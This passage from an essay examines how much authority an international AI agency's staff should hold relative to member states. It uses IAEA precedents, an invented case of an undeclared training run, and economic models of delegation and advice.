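# How much an international AI agency's staff should decide and how much its member states should

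## The steps from evidence to decision in an international agency

When states agree to limit something dangerous, they often set up an agency to check that every member keeps the agreement. The agency's expert staff, called the secretariat, shares power with the member states. The secretariat works under a director-general, whom the member states appoint for a fixed term. The member states sit in councils, where diplomats vote as their governments instruct. Agencies that control nuclear and chemical weapons have long faced the question of how much the staff should decide and how much the governments should. It became a current question for artificial intelligence in 2026, when companies, scholars and the UN secretary-general all called for some form of international oversight.

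No international agency yet inspects AI development, so predictions of how one would behave rely on older agencies and draft treaties. That reasoning may fail where data centres differ from uranium plants. But governments and inspectors have disputed more than once who may declare that a state has broken an agreement, and the record of those disputes is the best evidence available.

### Conference, council and secretariat

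Most agencies of this kind have three organs. All member states meet in the conference, usually once a year and with one vote each. The conference approves budgets and elects members to other bodies, but it is too large and meets too rarely to handle individual cases. A smaller council of member states governs the agency between those meetings. The secretariat does the daily work of inspecting, analysing and reporting.

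The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which states set up in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors measure material at nuclear sites and compare the results with the accounts that governments submit. Since 1997, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has carried out the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Its inspectors monitored the destruction of the stockpiles that members declared. They also visit chemical plants and investigate reports that chemical weapons have been used.

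Under the IAEA's statute, the council (there the Board of Governors) appoints the director-general for four years with the conference's approval. The director-general is "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board. Yet the staff may not take instructions from anyone outside the agency, and members promise not to try to influence them. These two rules are in tension because the Board is inside the agency and consists of governments. A government may not instruct an inspector directly, but with enough allies on the Board it can change the regulations under which the inspector works. Political scientists treat the arrangement as delegation, a conditional grant of authority that states can take back.

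The council's decisions also depend on who sits on it. The IAEA's statute reserves ten Board seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI council with the same rule would almost certainly seat the United States and China, which hold roughly 75 and 15 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to UN scientific panel figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Unless the treaty provided otherwise, the governments with the most to inspect would vote on every case, including their own.

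### Six decisions between suspicion and sanction

An agreement can give each of the following decisions to a different body.

1. Start an inquiry. Someone decides that a site or an event deserves a look, whether by a routine schedule, on the staff's initiative, at another state's request or by a council vote. Whoever can refuse at this point can end a case before any evidence exists.
2. Gather evidence. Inspectors choose where to go, what to measure, which records to copy and whom to interview.
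3. Report facts. The staff set down what they measured, when, and with what margin of error.
4. Say what the facts show. Someone draws a conclusion, for example that a sample contains a nerve agent and came from a particular stockpile. When the secretariat draws and reports it, the conclusion is a staff finding.
5. Determine a breach. A body with the legal power to do so rules that the state is in non-compliance, meaning that it has failed its obligations in the sense that triggers formal consequences.
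6. Choose the consequence. This can be anything from a request to correct the fault to suspension of membership rights or a report to the UN Security Council.

In practice, a case can return to an earlier step, as when a council finds the conclusion poorly supported and sends the inspectors out again. Still, it is fairly settled who takes the first and last steps. Staff normally gather evidence and report facts, since governments lack both the skills and the mutual trust to do it jointly. Governments normally choose the consequence, since they must carry it out.

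Most of the argument is about steps 4 and 5, which treaties do not always clearly separate. On the wording of the IAEA's statute alone, either the inspectors or the Board could claim the authority to rule on compliance. The statute gives inspectors the job of "determining whether there is compliance", but it also requires the Board to act on any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred".

### An undeclared training run

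Suppose a treaty obliges its members to declare every AI training run that uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. One member has a data centre with 40,000 AI chips, which it has declared as a site for serving finished models to customers. The agency's staff notice that the centre drew almost constant power for 60 days. Customer traffic normally rises and falls with the working day, while training runs steadily. Inspectors visit, count the chips and copy the network logs, which show the chips exchanging data in the dense, regular pattern of one large job.

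The agency then calculates how much computation the run used. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 40,000 of them could perform about 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 60 days at their peak rate. Real training never reaches that rate, and this run crossed the treaty's threshold only if the chips averaged more than about 48 percent of it. The agency's engineers estimate from the logs that the chips averaged between 35 and 55 percent, which puts the total between about 0.7 and 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The government replies that it ran several unrelated experiments, each far below the threshold, and that it no longer has the job records.

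Nobody disputes the chip count, the dates or the power curve. What happens next depends on who holds steps 4 and 5.

If the staff only report facts, a council of fifteen governments has to decide the rest. All fifteen read the same range of estimates, but the state's friends can point to the low end and its rivals to the high end without either side lying. Seven might vote to find a breach, with five against and three abstaining. If the treaty requires eight votes, the council finds no breach and the state keeps its model.

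Suppose the staff may also say what the facts show. The director-general then reports that the logs are consistent with one training run but not with several small ones, and that the run more likely than not exceeded the threshold. The council still rules, and it may still split seven to five. But the five governments have to reject an explicit conclusion, and a country that wants to act alone, for instance by stopping chip exports, can cite it. Some of the three abstainers may find abstention harder to explain. The staff also take a risk. If the lost records turn up and show 40 percent, the agency will have wrongly accused a member, and its next finding will be less credible.

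If the staff take both steps, the director-general declares non-compliance and no vote can block the ruling. The accused government then has a strong reason to try to cut the director-general's budget and oppose their reappointment. The other governments, who never agreed that there was a breach, may decline to impose any penalty. A ruling without consequences is perhaps the most likely result when the accused is a great power.

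The voting rule can matter as much as the choice of decision-maker. Suppose the director-general's declaration of a breach stands unless eight governments vote to overturn it. If the same five governments object and the same three abstain, the declaration stands. The evidence and everyone's opinions are the same as in the first version of the story. The only change is the default outcome, which is what happens when the council takes no decision.

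### Technical and political questions

The usual advice is to give technical questions to experts and political ones to governments. A question is technical if competent people with the same data and methods should reach the same answer regardless of nationality, as when counting chips. It is political if the answer depends on what people value, or on which burdens they are willing to bear and to impose on others, as when deciding whether to cut off a country's chip supply.

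Saying what the facts show is both at once. In the invented case, the director-general had to decide whether related experiments add up to one run, which the treaty may not define, and whether missing records count against the state that lost them. She also had to decide how sure to be before speaking, and here a little decision theory separates the two ingredients. Let *p* be the probability that the run crossed the threshold, *M* the harm of missing a real breach and *F* the harm of accusing an innocent state. Announcing a breach does less expected harm than silence when

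*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose the engineers put *p* at 60 percent. A government that thinks a missed breach is four times as bad as a false accusation should want an announcement whenever *p* is above 20 percent. A government with the opposite weights should want one only above 80 percent. The two governments therefore disagree about the finding even though they agree on every measurement. The engineers have special authority over the estimate of *p*, but not over how bad each kind of error is.

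Treaty drafters can settle part of this in advance by writing a standard of proof into the text, which leaves the staff a narrower and more technical job. Someone must still apply the standard to cases the drafters did not foresee. Having the staff publish only a probability does not help much, because the number depends on which innocent explanations they took seriously, and governments will read 60 percent as "probably" or "unproven," whichever suits them.

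Scientific bodies on AI have so far mostly presented evidence without recommending policy. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members, presented its first report in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues recount that its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because doing so would politicise the panel's role as a source of evidence. Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue similarly in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that scientists and engineers must supply the evidence but cannot resolve "distributional and political questions alone". Such restraint is easier for a panel that surveys AI in general than for an inspector examining one government's logs. Even the panel's members went beyond presenting evidence when they warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, because that warning expresses a view about how much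 certainty to demand.

### Where an AI agency stands in late 2026

As of December 2026, there is no AI counterpart to the IAEA or the OPCW. The closest planned body is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries, including China, Russia and Indonesia, agreed in July to establish in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists cooperation and global governance among the organization's aims and mentions no inspectors.

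Several of the year's proposals came from OpenAI. In May its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that it would support a US-led body with China as a member, as reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He compared the body to the IAEA and suggested building it by linking the US government's AI testing centre with other countries' safety institutes. Such a network could plausibly gather evidence and report facts, but it would lack the powers needed to rule on a state's conduct. In June OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist set out a more ambitious aim in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They wanted an international organization to make coordinated action possible, including a slowdown of frontier development when needed.

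In the *Financial Times* at the start of July, Sam Altman called for a US-led forum that would set standards, provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Of the six steps, expert analysis covers drawing conclusions from evidence, and withholding access to the technology is a consequence the forum could impose. This leaves a gap between the two, because somebody has to decide whether a participant has stopped following the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) identifies enforcement as the open question, since outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre.

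Chesterman and Hall, who had both worked on the UN's AI advisory body, answered Altman within days. They objected that his plan left out the UN, and called for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that a coalition of willing states could start without waiting for the United States or China. The agency would maintain a shared evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments build regulatory capacity, but it would not license every model. Chesterman and Hall give it much to do in the steps that deal with evidence, but they give nobody the power to declare a breach. That makes the agency easier to found, but postpones the dispute at the center of the invented case.

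The US government has resisted anything stronger. When the Security Council met on September 23 to discuss the risks of frontier AI, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that talks between countries must not slide into "global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two days later the White House announced a bilateral dialogue with China and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. At most the channel could prompt each government to conduct its own inquiry. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the two countries were still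 developing the channel in mid-November and also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models.

At the end of November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies accept shared limits on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that did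 not comply.

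## Why states delegate to international staff and what they risk

The people checking that companies kept within limits like those Altman and Brockman proposed would soon know more than the governments behind the agreement, and might want different things. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a patient or a lawyer's client, grants authority to an agent, such as the doctor or lawyer, who uses it on the principal's behalf.

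*Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) applied the idea to international organizations. It treats delegation as a grant of authority limited in time or scope, and counts a party as a principal only if it can both make the grant and revoke it. The power to impeach a president therefore doesn't make the US Congress the president's principal. Congress becomes a principal when it authorizes the president to write environmental rules on its behalf and can withdraw that authority. By the same test, the principal of an AI agency would be its member states acting together, because one powerful member could stop paying or leave but could not rewrite the mandate alone.

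### Gains from delegation, and agency slack

The most obvious gain from delegation is expertise. A single international staff can read a data centre's network logs, so a hundred governments don't each have to train engineers to do it, and rival states are more likely to accept the staff's readings than each other's. Delegation also makes promises easier to believe. A government that agrees to limit training runs will be tempted to reinterpret the limit when its leading company gets close to it, and other governments know this. They will trust its promise more if staff it cannot instruct judge whether the company has broken the limit. Staff can also settle disputes, and Hawkins and colleagues note that states have empowered some organizations to punish members for that purpose.

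These gains justify different amounts of authority. Expertise is a reason to let staff gather and interpret evidence. Credible commitment is a reason to let them also rule on breaches, because that is when governments are most tempted to go back on what they signed.

Delegation also risks agency slack, which is independent action that the principal does not want. Hawkins and colleagues divide it into shirking, where the agent makes too little effort, and slippage, where the agent moves policy towards its own preferences. In the invented case of the undeclared training run, shirking would mean inspectors skipping the tedious comparison of power data with network logs, and slippage would mean staff favouring the top of the 35 to 55 percent range because they think AI development is too dangerous. A council would find the slippage harder to detect, because the estimate rests on judgments that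 few diplomats can check.

States can screen candidates, monitor staff and punish them, with mixed success, but supervision also takes money and attention. Staff with a broad mandate may still have little freedom in practice. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq could largely choose which sites to visit and how to collect evidence, but according to Hawkins and colleagues they had little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results.

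Hawkins and colleagues expect states to delegate more as the gains from delegation grow, and less when members want different things or when voting rules do not match real power. Delegating to an AI agency would bring large gains, but both obstacles would be present. The United States and China disagree about much of what the agency would do, and in a conference with one vote per state, voting power would be distributed very differently from AI computing power.

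### The separate risk of being outvoted

Delegation gives authority to staff, while pooling gives it to a joint body of states that can decide without unanimity. Some governments that say they fear an international bureaucracy may really fear pooling, because other states could outvote them.

In *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, Hooghe and Marks (2014) scored 72 organizations on how much authority states delegate to staff and how far they pool authority by giving up their individual vetoes. They found almost no correlation between the two (r = 0.02). The International Maritime Organization, which makes rules for shipping, takes many decisions by simple majority, but its staff of about 300 mostly provide secretarial support to committees of governments. In the Andean Community, a bloc of South American countries, the secretariat drafts legislation and can take members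 to court, yet each government keeps a veto over final decisions.

In the training-run case, a state has lost through pooling if eight of fifteen governments find it in breach, and through delegation if the director-general makes the ruling alone. A government could accept one and refuse the other. The United States might well prefer an engineer's reading to a vote in which China's friends could decide the outcome, and China could have the same worry about America's friends. Hooghe and Marks found that organizations with a broad remit delegate more and pool less. An agency for AI alone would have a fairly narrow remit, which suggests that its members would accept majority voting more readily than a powerful staff. But this is a loose tendency across very different bodies, and none of them dealt with a technology in which two members hold most of the capacity.

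### A model of advice and delegation

How far a council should let its staff depart from its wishes depends on how badly it would decide without them. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani 2000) gives a simple model of this choice for financial advisers and their clients, and the model carries over easily to a council and its staff.

Suppose an agency must set the strictness of a safeguard, from −10 (very loose) to 10 (very strict). The right level for the council, *x*, is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and only the staff know it. If the agency adopts policy *a*, the council's loss is (*a* − *x*)², so an error of 4 units is four times as bad as an error of 2. If the council decides without knowing *x*, it picks 0, the middle of the range, and its average loss is 20²/12, or about 33.3.

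Now suppose the staff are biased and always want a policy 3 units stricter than the council does. If they decide, they choose *x* + 3 every time and the council loses 3² = 9. Although the policy is wrong in every case, the council still loses far less than it would by deciding alone.

If the council asks the staff for *x* and then chooses, the staff have a reason to exaggerate. If the council takes reports at face value, staff who see 2 will report 5. If it subtracts 3 from every report, they will add 6. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the staff reveal only which of several intervals contains *x*.

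With a bias of 3, there can be at most two intervals. The staff report "low" when *x* is below −6 and "high" when it is above. The council answers "low" with a policy of −8 and "high" with a policy of 2, the midpoints of the two intervals. The border falls at −6 because staff who see exactly −6 want a policy of −3, which is 5 units from either answer, so they do not care which message they send. A "low" report is quite precise, but it comes only one time in five. The rest of the time, the council learns only that *x* is somewhere between −6 and 10. Its average loss is

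0.2 × 4²/12 + 0.8 × 16²/12 = 17.3.

So the council's loss is nearly twice as large when the staff only advise as when the biased staff decide, and 17.3 is the best case for advice. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that advice can always lead to an equilibrium where the council ignores the staff and the staff, knowing this, gather no information.

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) proved more generally that a principal does better to hand control to a better-informed agent than to ask for advice, unless their conflict of interest is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Staff who decide for themselves use everything they know, whereas advisers hold information back because they expect the principal to correct for their bias.

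The council's average loss changes with the size of the bias:

| Staff bias | Staff decide | Staff decide under a cap | Staff advise, best case | Council decides blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 17.3 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 6 | 36.0 | 21.6 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Once the staff's bias reaches 5, their advice carries no information. Delegation becomes worse than deciding blind only when the bias exceeds about 5.8, the point at which its square passes 33.3. Between those two values, the council should still let the staff decide, even though it can learn nothing from their advice.

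The column with a cap is probably the most useful for treaty drafters. Here the council lets the staff choose freely up to a ceiling that it fixes in advance. With a bias of 3, the best ceiling is 7, which stops the staff from overshooting when *x* is high. Ceilings help most when the staff's bias is largest. At a bias of 6, the council does worse with unconstrained staff than with no staff, but a ceiling of 4 cuts the loss to 21.6.

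A veto works less well than a ceiling. Dessein found that a principal who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who gives it up, unless the conflict between principal and agent is extreme. A veto lets the council react to what the staff reveal, which gives them a reason to reveal less. A ceiling avoids this because it is set before they speak. Delegation also depends heavily on the council keeping its word. When staff with a known bias of 3 choose 5, the council can work out that *x* is 2 and will want to change the policy. If it can do so by an ordinary vote, the staff are only advisers, even if the treaty calls them decision-makers.

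Dessein's ranking reverses when the principal can limit how precise the expert's information is, according to *Informational control and organizational design*. If the inspectors' instruments in the example above show only which third of the range contains *x*, staff who see the bottom third want a policy of −3.67. An honest report leads the council to −6.67, 3 units away, while a false report of the middle third leads it to 0, 3.67 units away. So they tell the truth, and the council loses only 3.7 on average. A treaty that restricts what inspectors may see, perhaps to protect trade secrets, could make their advice more honest as well as less detailed.

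The other exception concerns rulings on breach. *Accept or Reject* finds that for yes-or-no choices like these, informative advice and delegation give the same outcome. Suppose the staff want to announce a breach whenever its probability is above 40 percent, the council's threshold is 60 percent, and every probability from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely beforehand. The staff will report a breach in every case above 40 percent. The council infers that the probability averages 70 percent in those cases, which is above its own threshold, so it rules as the staff would have. If its threshold were 80 percent, it would ignore the report, but then it should not have delegated either. If this is right, who formally declares a breach matters less than diplomats tend to assume, at least when the council has a single view.

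### Divided councils and cautious staff

The model's largest omission is disagreement within the council. Suppose the staff still want a policy 3 units stricter than the middle government does, while another government wants one 2 units looser. That government loses 25 if the staff decide and 21.3 if they only advise. A government that wants a policy more than about 4 units looser than the middle one does is better off with the council deciding without the staff's information than with the staff deciding. Governments can therefore disagree about how much power the staff should have even when they all accept that the staff are the best informed.

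The model also assumes that the staff know *x* exactly. If their estimates have an average squared error of 25, letting them decide gives a loss of 9 + 25 = 34, slightly more than deciding without any information. A council can judge that error from an agency's record, but a new AI agency would have none. The model also assumes that nobody can check what the staff report. In practice, inspectors can give power curves and logs to governments' own engineers, which leaves the staff less room to slant their reports than the figures suggest.

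Nor do the model's staff care about losing a vote. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2023), in *A Political Economy of International Organizations*, study staff who do. Their secretariat proposes projects to its members, as the World Bank's does. One powerful member cares about its political interests and the others about the quality of the projects. Preparing a proposal costs the staff *c*, approval brings them a benefit ψ, and a rejection costs them ρ in reputation. They propose a project only if the chance of approval is at least

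(*c* + ρ) / (ψ + ρ).

With *c* = 1 and ψ = 4, staff who do not mind rejection go ahead once the chance of approval reaches 25 percent. If they lose 8 from a rejection, they wait until it reaches 75 percent.

The powerful member's votes then matter a great deal. If it holds 20 percent of them, a project it supports needs 37.5 percent of the remaining votes to pass, and a project it opposes needs 62.5 percent. So the staff want stronger evidence of quality before they propose something this member dislikes, even though they have no sympathy for its aims. Inspectors deciding whether to find a great power or its ally in breach would be in much the same position, and would want stronger evidence even if the powerful state made no threats.

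Expertise reduces the shading, because the other members trust the staff's evidence over their own impressions. But Malis and colleagues find that very expert staff can serve the other members so well that the powerful member prefers to leave. In their model, if the powerful member has a veto, the staff shade everything in its favour and the other states have almost no reason to join. This result is relevant to an AI council, where the United States and China might each demand a veto, though the model has only one powerful member.

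### When governments believe a warning

Some international staff can only warn governments, not make decisions. Fang and Stone (2012), in *International Organizations as Policy Advisors*, ask when a government should believe such warnings. In their model, an organization sees an imperfect sign of whether a crisis is coming and sends the government a message. The government then sets policy itself or hands the decision to a domestic expert, who has better information than the organization. Only the government bears the burden of acting.

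If the expert wants exactly what the organization wants, the organization would like the expert to take over whether or not there are signs of a crisis. It therefore has a reason to announce a crisis every time, so the government ignores its warnings. If the expert is probably an activist who would order drastic measures even in quiet times, the organization warns only when it has seen signs of a crisis, because it does not want drastic measures without one. The government can then believe the warning. An expert who probably favours doing nothing does not make the warnings believable, because a false alarm then does the organization no harm.

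For AI, this means an agency's warnings might carry the most weight where the national AI safety institute has a reputation for wanting strict controls whatever the evidence. This odd conclusion assumes a single warning. An agency that warns year after year builds up a record, which governments can judge directly. Fang and Stone illustrate their model with China in 2007, when a new international climate report reached the Politburo and an expert on renewable energy in cars became science minister. These events fit their model, but they would also fit several others.

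### Trustees and bureaucracies

In all of these models, a difference between what staff want and what governments want is a problem. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that states need this difference when they delegate to make their promises credible. A central bank that shared the government's wish for low interest rates before an election would be useless as a guard against inflation, so governments appoint bankers who do not share it. Majone saw such people as trustees rather than agents. Karen Alter, who studies international courts, similarly argued that states choose judges for their professional standing and expect them to use their own judgment. A judge who gave in to threats over reappointment would lose the authority that made the appointment worthwhile.

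On this view, the 3 units in the numerical example could measure how far the council, rather than the staff, has drifted from the treaty it signed. Whether the gap counts as slippage or loyalty depends on whether the staff are judged by what governments want today or by what they originally agreed. The IAEA's statute supports both readings, because its rules on Board control and outside instructions conflict.

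Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, make a deeper objection to principal-agent theory. Its theorists must specify in advance what the staff want, and usually assume it is bigger budgets and wider powers. Yet many NATO officials opposed its expansion. Barnett and Finnemore argue that international bureaucracies have authority of their own, because people defer to expertise and to impersonal rules. That authority includes the power to classify. The UN refugee agency's working definition of a refugee, for example, affects what happens to thousands of people, and no council votes on each of them. An AI agency would acquire the same kind of power the first time its engineers decided whether several related experiments count as one training run.

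The habits that give a bureaucracy its authority can also make it fail. Barnett and Finnemore use the word "pathologies" for cases where an organization's own culture defeats its purpose, as when staff follow rules at the expense of the mission. An AI agency might keep carefully counting training operations after the most dangerous advances have begun to come from elsewhere. A principal-agent theorist would find no fault with its staff, who would be neither lazy nor disloyal, so threatening their budget or jobs would not help.

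### What the older agencies can test

These accounts lead to different expectations about existing agencies. If staff fear defeat in the council, we would expect them to write vaguer reports, or require more proof, when the accused state has powerful allies. Researchers could look for this pattern in several of the IAEA's dealings with its Board. The results will be hard to interpret, because a cautious report may honestly reflect weak evidence or understate strong evidence, and readers can't tell which until they learn what the inspectors knew at the time.

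The chemical weapons cases can help test the claim that it matters little whether the staff or the council formally makes a yes-or-no ruling. If the claim is right, governments that trusted the OPCW's inspectors would have acted on their findings even before the inspectors had a mandate to name a culprit. Otherwise, gaining that mandate should have changed what governments did.

Health emergencies show the difference between agents and trustees. The WHO's director-general can declare one even if the affected state objects. An agent, who depends on governments for money and reappointment, would be expected to hesitate when they object, whereas a trustee would not. In a pathology, officials would instead apply their criteria correctly to a case the criteria do not fit.

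In Malis and colleagues' model, a powerful state may abandon a body whose experts no longer need that state's support. The trade cases can test this. For an AI agency, this would be the most serious risk, because the agency could hardly work without the United States and China.

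## How the IAEA separates reporting from ruling on compliance

The IAEA is the best place to test whether staff write more cautiously about states with powerful allies. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, says it has more experience with suspected violations than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined. Since 2003, its staff have described what a state did and left the Board to decide whether that amounts to non-compliance. They began doing this during a dispute over Iran, and the agency's founding statute does not require it.

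### From the inspector to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the statute, inspectors who discover non-compliance must tell the director-general, who must pass their report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to correct it and "shall report the non-compliance" to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state does not correct the non-compliance, the Board can withdraw the agency's technical assistance or suspend the state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto them.

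The article allows an inspector's finding to start a process that ends at the United Nations in New York. In practice, cases move more slowly and involve more people than its wording suggests. An inspector who finds a mismatch in the accounts usually asks the plant operator about it first, then tells a section head in Vienna. If the question stays open, it reaches the deputy director-general in charge of inspections, who sends the director-general a monthly list of discrepancies. Most have mundane causes, such as broken equipment. The director-general may call in the state's ambassador or fly to its capital before he writes anything for the Board.

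These early choices determine which cases the Board sees. When inspectors first compared North Korea's nuclear material with its declaration, the gap was 60 grams, below the 100-gram threshold for a discrepancy. Olli Heinonen, one of the inspectors, wanted to tell the director-general anyway because he suspected there was more, and after considerable debate the staff did so. The threat of a report can also be enough to make a state back down. In a dispute over uranium particles at an Egyptian research site, Egypt's ambassador wrote a letter accusing the agency of incompetence or ill will. Mohamed ElBaradei, then director-general, replied that he would give the Board a detailed account of Egypt's own incompetence unless the ambassador withdrew the letter, and a conciliatory one arrived within days.

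### "Shall" and "may"

States without nuclear weapons that join the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promise not to acquire any and sign a safeguards agreement with the agency. These agreements follow a 1972 model, whose wording on violations is looser than the statute's and does not include the word "non-compliance".

Under paragraph 18 of the model, the Board can call on a state to take any step that is "essential and urgent" for verification, even while the state and the IAEA are still arguing about it. Under paragraph 19, if the Board finds that inspectors cannot "verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons, it "may make the reports" described in Article XII.C. The Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

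The double negative in paragraph 19 makes the Board's job much easier. Proving that a government moved uranium into a weapons programme is very hard, and inspectors are unlikely ever to find a bomb, but they can easily show that they asked to see the uranium and were refused. The Board can act on that refusal, which nobody disputes, even though it still doesn't know where the uranium went.

Lawyers disagree about whether the word "may" lets the Board decide not to report a finding of non-compliance to the Security Council. In November 2003 the agency's legal office advised that it does. Laura Rockwood, a former legal adviser at the agency, defends this view, arguing that the statute takes effect only through each state's agreement and that some states with agreements are not members of the agency.

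Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, drew a different conclusion from the negotiating history. The drafters worried that the agency would almost never be able to prove diversion. Carlson thinks they wrote "may" so that the Board could find non-compliance on sufficient suspicion. Once it does, he argues, the statute obliges it to report. His account of what the drafters wanted is persuasive, but the Board has acted as the legal office advised. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but did not report it to the Security Council until February 2006.

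Paragraph 19 does not let the Board treat every gap in its knowledge as proof of guilt. Carlson takes the usual standard of proof to be the balance of probabilities, so staff must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation a state offers. A state that has failed to declare something must show that it wasn't hiding diversion. If a state refuses to cooperate at all, the refusal is itself a serious enough breach that the Board does not need to decide whether there was diversion.

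### Eight cases to 2015

By 2015 the staff had reported eight states to the Board. Findlay compared the terms the director-general and the Board used in each case. The table lists votes for, votes against and abstentions where the Board voted on a finding of non-compliance and Findlay gives the count.

| Case | Director-general's term | Board's term | Board's response | Report to Security Council |
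|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Non-compliance | Non-compliance | Resolution, 31–1–3 | Yes, though the Security Council was already dealing with it |
| Romania, 1992 | Non-compliance (orally) | Non-compliance | Chair's statement | Yes, for information |
| North Korea, 1993 | Non-compliance | Non-compliance | Resolution, 28–2–4 | Yes |
| Iran, 2003–2006 | Breach | Non-compliance | Resolution, 22–1–12 | Yes, after a delay |
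| Libya, 2004 | Breach | Non-compliance | Resolution | Yes, for information |
| South Korea, 2004 | Failures to report; serious concern | Same as the director-general | Chair's statement | No |
| Egypt, 2005 | Repeated failures; matter of concern | Same as the director-general | Chair's statement | No |
| Syria, 2011 | None | Non-compliance | Resolution, 17–6–11 | Yes |

In the first three cases, the director-general reported "non-compliance" and the Board repeated the term. From Iran onwards, the director-general avoided the term, and the Board used it in three of the five cases.

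Libya's case tests the theory that staff go easy on states with friends. Its government admitted in December 2003 to a secret enrichment programme and invited inspectors in, which left little to dispute. ElBaradei still wrote "breach" rather than "non-compliance". By then, using the milder word was general policy and not a favour to one state, although the policy had begun with a state that did have friends.

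### Why the staff dropped the word in 2003

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. The United States wanted the Board to find Iran in non-compliance at once, and pressed ElBaradei to use the term "non-compliance" in his first written report, in June 2003. If the statute's "shall" applied, the Board would have had to send the case to the Security Council once it accepted that term, less than three months after the US-led invasion of Iraq.

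ElBaradei instead wrote of "failures", and in November, after Iran had admitted more, he wrote of "breaches". His lawyers told him that "breach", "failure to comply" and "non-compliance" meant the same thing and that he could choose among them.

ElBaradei later explained that he had not wanted to prejudice the Board. Findlay adds practical reasons for a director-general to avoid the word. A state may cooperate sooner if nobody has yet condemned it, and the staff lose control of a case once it reaches the UN Security Council. Accusing a state would be especially damaging to the staff if the Board then rejected the accusation. The model by Malis and colleagues includes this damage to reputation from losing a vote. Rockwood recalled that the Board had broadly agreed that a violation had occurred in the earlier cases but was split over Iran. So the staff became more careful when they were more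 likely to lose, as the model predicts. But ElBaradei had other motives too. He had been unable to prevent the war in Iraq, and people sympathetic to him say that he wanted to give diplomacy more time.

Australia's delegation objected that leaving out the word "non-compliance" was itself a political decision, but Findlay thinks the staff stayed out of politics by keeping to technical description. The record partly supports the Australians, because the staff's wording did affect the Board. In November 2003 the Board copied the staff's words "failures" and "breaches" into its own resolution, and it took almost two more years to find non-compliance. It also delayed partly because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and had agreed to keep the case away from the Security Council during the talks.

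The staff avoided one legal term but still had to interpret their evidence. ElBaradei also reported in November 2003 that there was "no evidence" so far linking Iran's hidden activities to a weapons programme. This was accurate in the sense that he had no proof, but the US government read it as an acquittal and accused the agency of dismissing facts its own inspectors had uncovered.

### Why South Korea and Egypt escaped a determination

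In August 2004 South Korea told the agency that scientists at a research institute had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000 without declaring it. Inspectors then learned of other undeclared work, including plutonium experiments in the early 1980s. ElBaradei, the director general, called the failures "a matter of serious concern". Egypt's case followed within months, after staff noticed signs in scientific publications of undeclared work, some of it 40 years old. Both times, the chair of the Board summed up the discussion in his terms, and the Board passed no resolution.

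Carlson explains that, legally, non-compliance means a material breach, one that defeats the purpose of the agreement. Both countries had poor regulatory oversight, and the amounts of nuclear material were tiny compared with a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for one bomb. Both also cooperated once the agency had found out what they had done. The Board could reasonably conclude that neither had diverted anything to weapons.

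Politics probably mattered as well. South Korea lobbied hard in Washington to avoid being grouped with North Korea and Iran. Pierre Goldschmidt, then head of the inspections department, thought South Korea was clearly in non-compliance and pointed out that it had refused to let inspectors visit its laser laboratory in 2002 and 2003.

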